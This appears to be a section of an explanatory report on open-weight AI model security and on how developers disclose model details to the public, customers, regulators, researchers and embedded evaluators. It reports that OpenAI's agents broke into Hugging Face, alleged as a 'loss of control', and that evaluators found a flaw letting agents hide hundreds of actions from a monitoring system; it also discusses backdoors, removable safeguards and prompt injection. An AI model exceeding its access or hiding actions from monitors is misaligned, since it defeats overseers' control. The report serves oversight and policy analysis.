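A hospital that runs its own copy of an open-weight model doesn't have to send patients' letters to a provider. The model also stays the same until the hospital replaces it, which the hospital can confirm by comparing the file's hash with an earlier one. If a consultant finds a dangerous omission in a summary, the team can rerun the letter on the same weights, even months later. Renting an open-weight model from a hosting company doesn't bring this benefit, since most of the unannounced changes that Chauvin and colleagues detected affected open-weight models on other companies' servers.

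In return, the hospital does work that a provider would otherwise do. It must secure the server, supply its own filters and watch for misuse. It must also retest the model after any fine-tuning, because even harmless training data can weaken a model's safeguards.

Local models can help in an emergency. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face used open models in its defence because it couldn't get access to sufficiently capable closed ones, according to Philip Rathle of the software company Neo4j, cited in Cybernews' *Open models promise cheaper AI. But can they keep it secure?*

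Published weights also let outsiders run backdoor scanners and repeat each other's experiments, though they can't repeat the original training without the data and code. Such work has exposed flaws, such as the book that Llama 3.1 70B had memorised and safeguards that were easier to remove than their inventors had claimed. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, measured the hacking ability of GLM-5.2, for which Z.AI had reported no benchmark results. This outside check was useful, but CAISI could have run such tests through an API.

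No one seems to have publicly reported finding a planted backdoor in a major developer's model by examining its published weights. Such backdoors may be rare, or scanners may miss them. Some developers also discourage the search. Casper and colleagues report that several major open-weight developers don't consistently promise legal protection to researchers who test their safeguards in good faith, and that some put legal or technical obstacles in their way.

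### The comparison with open-source software

Supporters of open weights often appeal to the history of open-source software. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter dated 24 July, begins with the programmers who shared their code in the 1980s and says that open-source software now supports most of the internet. Mazin Gilbert, who directs the Linux Foundation's Agentic AI Foundation, told Cybernews that everyone can see an open model's vulnerabilities, but that this also makes it possible to fix them.

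This is true of source code. Suppose a dishonest programmer adds a line to a loan program:

if name == "zorvex": approve()

A reviewer who reads the line knows what it does and can delete it without affecting other applicants. The simple spam filter described earlier is almost as easy to check. It has one weight for each word, so a reviewer could look up "zorvex" and find a suspiciously negative weight.

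A large language model has billions of weights, and each is used in many tasks. A reviewer who opens the file sees numbers such as 0.0132 and −0.2071, none of which stands for a rule about "zorvex". Scanners find only some backdoors. Publishing the weights therefore lets people test the model but does not make its flaws visible in the way Gilbert describes.

A programmer can often remove a software bug by changing one line, but a model's developer usually has to train the model further, which may only make the bad behaviour rarer and may change other behaviour too.

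Weights are closer to a compiled program, the machine-readable file a computer produces from source code. The training data and code are closer to the source, although even someone with both can't tell from reading them how the finished model will behave. The history of open-source software is therefore a better argument for publishing data and code than for publishing weights alone. Stanford HAI's *Open-Weight Models Aren't Enough* (2026) makes a similar case for truly open-source models.

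Models with published weights do resemble open-source software in other respects. Many independent testers can find problems in a program or a model that one company misses. Open-source projects can't force people to update either, so old versions of their software stay in use for years.

### The debate since 2024

In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, an agency of the US Department of Commerce, recommended that the government watch for risks from open weights but not restrict the weights of the systems then available (NTIA, 2024). The agency focused on marginal risk, meaning the harm that open weights add to what people could already do with closed models and other tools. Nextgov's *NTIA advocates open AI model weights in report to White House* (2024) quotes the agency as calling this risk extremely difficult to quantify. The agency also admitted that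 it could offer little insight into future models, so its recommendation can't settle the question for the models of 2026.

Open models have since come much closer to closed ones. Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* cites a September 2026 estimate by Mozilla that they trail by just over four months. The July 2026 letter urged Washington not to restrict open models. Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026) counts 235 companies among its signatories and quotes its argument that closed models can also be "breached, misused, or fail". Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) notes that Google and OpenAI signed, although both offer mostly closed models. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) likewise argues that open-weight systems are not inherently less secure. The Cato Institute's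 *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat* argues that government restrictions are currently a greater danger than the models.

Anthropic did not sign. Guillaume Princen, its head of international business, says open-weight models carry "more risk by definition". Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, denies ever advocating a ban and, according to Fierce Network's *China races ahead in open AI*, calls open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". But Anthropic objects to GLM-5.3, which Z.AI released in August 2026. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, reports Anthropic's view that the model poses a major risk of cyberattacks because anyone can download and modify it.

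Both sides have money at stake. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute told Tom's Hardware that many safety warnings are sincere, but that companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI are also vulnerable to cheaper open competitors. The letter's signatories include Nvidia and Dell, which sell hardware for running open models.

Anthropic and the signatories are also partly arguing about different things. Anthropic is mainly worried about what people will do with a model, and the evidence supports it there, since anyone with modest skill can remove the safeguards and nobody can recall the copies. The signatories have a stronger case on the security of the organisations that use models. A hospital with a capable security team can test and control a downloaded model in ways that a hosted one doesn't allow, though a hospital without such a team may be safer with a provider that installs fixes for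 it.

Staged release is a compromise between the two positions. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.AI first gave GLM-5.3 only to selected security partners, who used it in controlled environments. Z.AI then widened access and offered an API, and it published the weights after completing its safety evaluations. Staged release gives outsiders a chance to find flaws while the developer can still fix them for every user at once, but it can't help with a flaw that someone discovers after the weights are out. Casper and colleagues examined 2025 documentation from ten developers, and none of it mentioned releasing a model in stages.

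## Who has to be told what about a model's design?

A developer can publish some information about a model and show the rest only to people who need it and can keep it safe, just as it can release the model to a few trusted partners first. The law now requires some of this disclosure, and some still depends on companies' voluntary promises.

### The public

The main public source on a commercial model is usually its *system card*, a report the developer publishes when it releases the model. A typical card gives the results of tests for dangerous abilities and describes the safeguards, often with figures on how well the model resists jailbreaks and prompt injection. It usually contains little about where the training data came from, how the filters work or how the company protects the weights.

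Some of these omissions are sensible, because a list of successful attack prompts would help attackers. Others make the card hard to interpret. If a card reports that prompt injection succeeded in 1% of tests, readers need to know whether the attackers could adapt to the defences, because Spotlighting did as well against fixed attacks but failed against adaptive ones. A developer could say which kind of attack the testers used, how many attempts they made, and whether the filters were on, without telling attackers much.

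*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on how much they disclose, using 100 indicators worth one point each.

| Part of the index | Indicators | Average score | A security-related indicator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resources used to build the model | 34 | 9.2 | The five largest public datasets used |
| The model and its release | 30 | 13.8 | Measures against theft of the weights |
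| Use after release | 36 | 17.8 | Policy on legal action against good-faith testers |

Seven companies submitted reports on themselves. The researchers compiled reports on the other six from public information, with help from an AI agent. Two people scored every indicator independently and agreed 89.4% of the time. Each company could then respond, which raised scores by almost ten points on average.

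The average total was 41, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Companies' behaviour changed less than this fall suggests, because 55 of the indicators were new and the researchers had made others stricter. Four companies also scored badly in their first year in the index, and without them the average would have been about 49. But some companies became more secretive. For example, AI21 Labs disclosed its training compute in the 2024 index but not in the 2025 one.

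According to Stanford CRFM's results summary, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), six companies, including Google and OpenAI, earned no points for disclosing information about the model itself, such as its size and architecture. The lack of information about training data is a bigger problem for anyone worried about poisoning. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each scored at most 3 of the 34 points for resources, which include data.

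The index measures disclosure, not security, so a company that describes weak measures against theft can score higher on theft prevention than one that keeps excellent measures secret. The scores also apply only to models that were current in May 2025.

### Customers

Customers need more detail about the product they are buying. NCSC's *Guidelines for secure AI system development*, which agencies from 18 countries published in 2023, says that users often lack the visibility or expertise to assess an AI system's risks. It therefore makes suppliers responsible for security further down the supply chain and asks them to tell customers about any risks they can't remove.

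An *AI bill of materials* (AIBOM) lists some of this information in a standard format. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) led agencies from seven other countries, including the UK and the US, in issuing guidance, updated in March 2026, that asks organisations to require and maintain such a list or equivalent documentation. An entry for the hospital's letter-summarising product might look like this, with invented names.

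| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Product | LetterBrief 2.3 |
| Base model | Heron-8B, version 1.1, open-weight |
| Hash of the delivered weights | 9f2c…41ab |
| Base model's training data | Public web pages collected in June 2025; other sources not disclosed |
| Fine-tuning data | 40,000 synthetic letters, version 5, with a hash of the files |
| Other software | Document reader 1.9, model server 4.2 |
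| Known limitations | The supplier tested it only on letters in English |

If researchers report a flaw in Heron-8B, the hospital can see at once from the list that its product may be affected. The list also helps when someone discovers poisoned documents in a dataset, because every customer whose list includes that dataset knows to ask the supplier about it.

The list can't reveal poisoned data that nobody has found. One line of the entry above covers an enormous collection of web pages, and 250 documents among them could be enough to plant a simple backdoor. The hashes don't help because, as the Australian Cyber Security Centre points out, they don't cover changes made to data before publication. For a dataset that consists of web addresses, the supplier needs to hash the files it downloaded, because a hash of the address list stays the same when the files at those addresses change.

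The guidance also recommends *reproducible builds*, in which a customer assembles the model from its components and checks that the result matches the supplier's. This works well for ordinary software, but for a large model it would mean repeating the training, which is rarely practical.

A supplier writes its own bill of materials, so the list's reliability depends on the supplier's honesty and knowledge. Attackers can also learn from it which base model to practise on. The supplier can reduce that risk by giving the list to customers under a confidentiality agreement, but a list shared with thousands of customers won't stay secret for long.

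### Regulators

Regulators can demand information that a company would refuse to give customers. The European Union's AI Act has the most detailed rules. Article 53 requires the developer of a general-purpose model, such as a large language model, to prepare documents for three audiences:

- The EU's AI Office and national authorities can ask for technical documentation, including the architecture and how the developer trained and tested the model.
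- Companies that build the model into their own products must receive enough information to understand its abilities and limits.
- The public must get a summary of the training content.

A hospital that builds its own system on the model belongs to the second group, but one that buys a finished service generally doesn't. Free and open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless they pose "systemic risk", the Act's category for the most capable models.

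Article 55 also requires developers of models in that category to carry out and document adversarial testing, report serious incidents, and adequately protect both the model and the physical infrastructure it runs on. Article 15 requires "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring or in some medical devices, to withstand attacks. The attacks it lists include data poisoning, adversarial examples and attacks on confidentiality.

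Companies might reasonably worry about handing over such material, but Article 78 obliges the authorities to protect trade secrets and source code, ask only for what they strictly need, secure what they receive, and delete it when they no longer need it. These protections make regulators a suitable audience for details of defences, though a government database of every leading developer's weaknesses would attract spies.

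The Commission gained the power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models on 2 August 2026 and requested information about security practices later that month. Amendments adopted in 2026 postponed the high-risk rules.

| Rule | What it requires | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 53 and 55 | Documentation; testing and protection of the most capable models | In force for new models since August 2025; models released earlier have until August 2027 |
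| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Resistance to attack in high-risk systems | Applies from December 2027, or August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
| UK code of practice and ETSI EN 304 223 | Records of data and models, hashes of shared components | Voluntary |
| California SB 53 | Published safety framework, incident reports | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Published safety framework, incident reports | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
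| Illinois SB 315 | Independent audits with published summaries | Audits required from 1 January 2028 |

The UK government published its voluntary code on AI cyber security in January 2025. The code has 13 principles, and the European standards body ETSI has turned it into a standard that buyers can cite in contracts. That could give the code some force, since a supplier that agrees to the standard in a contract can be held to it.

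California's law requires large developers to describe publicly how they secure unreleased weights, but lets them remove details to protect trade secrets or security. If they do, they must explain what kind of information they removed and why, and keep the full version for five years. This is a good compromise because readers learn that something is missing and investigators can ask for the full version later.

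The Illinois law goes further by requiring outside audits. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that the law applies to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The audits will test whether companies comply with their obligations, so they may reveal little about a weakness that no rule or company policy addresses.

Regulators can also seek records through the courts, and a lawsuit can bring out internal documents that no system card would contain. California sued OpenAI in November 2026. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports the state's unproven allegation that the Hugging Face break-in was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control".

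### Researchers who find flaws

Under *coordinated disclosure*, a researcher reports a flaw privately, gives the company a deadline to fix it, and then publishes, as Carlini and colleagues did with their last-layer attack. The deadline gives the company time to protect its customers but prevents it from suppressing the finding.

AI flaws complicate each step. If an attack prompt works on several companies' models, the researcher must warn all of them, and any one of them could leak it. No company can repair every downloaded copy of an open-weight model. It can also be hard to say when a flaw is fixed. If an attack succeeded in 12 of 400 attempts before an update and in 2 of 400 afterwards, the developer has reduced the problem without removing it.

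Researchers also take legal risks. Many companies' terms forbid attempts to get past safeguards, so an honest tester can lose an account or face a lawsuit. A *safe harbour* is a company's promise not to punish research done in good faith. It can't stop a prosecutor or another company from acting, so researchers may still want legal protection. A *bug bounty* pays people who report flaws. Wan and colleagues credited OpenAI, but not Anthropic, with disclosing a public bounty programme that covered its flagship model in 2025.

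Software companies record known flaws in a shared list called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), which gives each flaw a number and names the affected product and versions. EchoLeak fitted this system fairly well because it was a specific attack path through one product, and Microsoft could close it. A general tendency of models to obey instructions in emails fits badly, because dozens of models may have it to different degrees and a hosted model can change without a new version number.

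Other databases fill part of the gap. MITRE's ATLAS describes attack techniques, and the AI Incident Database collects harmful events, but neither is designed to let a hospital check whether a product it uses is affected. A more useful record would include which models the researcher tested and when, and how often the attack worked before and after the fix. The exact prompt could stay private until the affected companies had responded.

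### Evaluators inside the companies

Auditors need deeper access to examine evidence that is too sensitive to publish and too technical for a customer to use. In September 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors, so it lets evaluators see the evidence and report their conclusions.

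Anthropic has come closer to keeping its promise. In October it gave six METR employees office space, company computers and access broadly comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. METR can publish without approval. But evaluators in the lowest of three tiers, such as the biosafety organisation SecureBio, need Anthropic's permission to publish, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

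OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. The terms differ between evaluators. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describe the two arrangements compared here with METR's at Anthropic.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
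|---|---|---|---|
| Size or length | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Contact with staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | Approved staff; evaluators must involve OpenAI before substantive talks with others | Approved researchers |
| What the company may remove from a report | Narrow categories, such as customer data and some architecture details | Confidential information, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
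| May the evaluators explain these limits publicly? | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Transluce also can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, and says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale points out that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, where employees might mention problems that outsiders wouldn't think to ask about. OpenAI replies that no standards for such work exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them.

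Zvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* reports that three safety researchers OpenAI had recently fired see the programme as a retreat from the September promise. They may hold a grudge, but Transluce's own description supports their main point. OpenAI has brought in credible evaluators and given them useful access, which improves on testing through an API, but it has not yet given them what its chief executive promised.

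Evaluators can find serious flaws even with limited access. Between 21 July and 11 August, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to examine OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they found several new vulnerabilities, one of which could have let agents hide hundreds of actions. OpenAI said it had fixed all the vulnerabilities that affected its working safeguards, but the evaluators hadn't checked the fixes.

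These programmes are less useful for answering the hospital's questions. OpenAI's four assessments mainly concern whether models misbehave and whether the company would notice. Their published aims don't include testing whether a spy could steal the weights or whether someone has poisoned the training data. METR's wider access at Anthropic covers safety practices and risk management, so METR could in principle examine weight security too.

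### Objections to graded disclosure

Deep audits take skilled people and much time. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the outside team investigating the Hugging Face attack had six days on site and so much material that it had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which it considered less reliable than people. (The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI.) Cost is a weak objection for the largest developers, since six auditors at $500,000 a year each would cost $3 million, or 0.6% of revenue for a company at the Illinois threshold. The shortage of qualified auditors is harder to solve and is a good reason to reserve the deepest audits for the most capable models. Smaller developers can still publish their test methods and supply a bill of materials.

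Every auditor is another person who could leak information. To limit this risk in its summer pilot, OpenAI accompanied the two researchers and gave them devices that never left the building. Its newer protocols include disclosure of conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods. Auditors will still remember what they saw, but such measures make it hard for them to carry away weights or documents.

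Auditors also need to keep secrets from developers, because a company that sees the test questions can train its model to pass. MINT Research describes a pilot in which the auditing institute AVERI tested a technical arrangement under which Google could not see the evaluator's prompts. If this works at scale, the same evaluation could protect both the company's model and the auditor's test.

Independence is a more serious problem, because the company being audited usually chooses the auditor and sets the terms. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve its post, which METR (2026) disclosed at the top. Anthropic's first embedded evaluator was the consultancy Accenture. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic pays Accenture directly for this work, and the two companies already run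 a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. Transluce refuses payment from OpenAI for its pilot, though OpenAI still approves Transluce's staff and decides whether to grant its requests for more access.

A charity with other donors can refuse payment from the companies it audits, but a whole profession can't be funded that way. Financial auditors have long taken fees from the companies they examine, under rules that limit their other business with those clients and penalise false reports. AI auditing has few such rules. Until it has more, an auditor's most valuable protection is the right to tell the public what the company refused to show.

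Developers' own principles can also restrict auditors. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI wants time to fix problems before assessors publish their findings. This delay is reasonable for a flaw that attackers could exploit, provided there is a deadline, but much less reasonable for a finding that a company broke its own safety policy, since publishing that gives attackers nothing to use.

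Trade secrets cause the most visible conflict. In November METR published a heavily redacted study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, a project separate from the embedded programme. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that the redactions make the study harder to check, but says the missing details were commercially sensitive and could have shown others how to go faster. METR, quoted in Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says the redactions removed some of the findings that most informed its conclusions about risk.

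Both sides have a point. The public can't tell from the redacted report whether Anthropic removed too much, so someone outside the company's management needs to read the full version. Transluce will give its unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which is better than giving them only to the managers under review. A regulator bound by rules like those in Article 78 would be better still, because it is independent of the company and can order changes.
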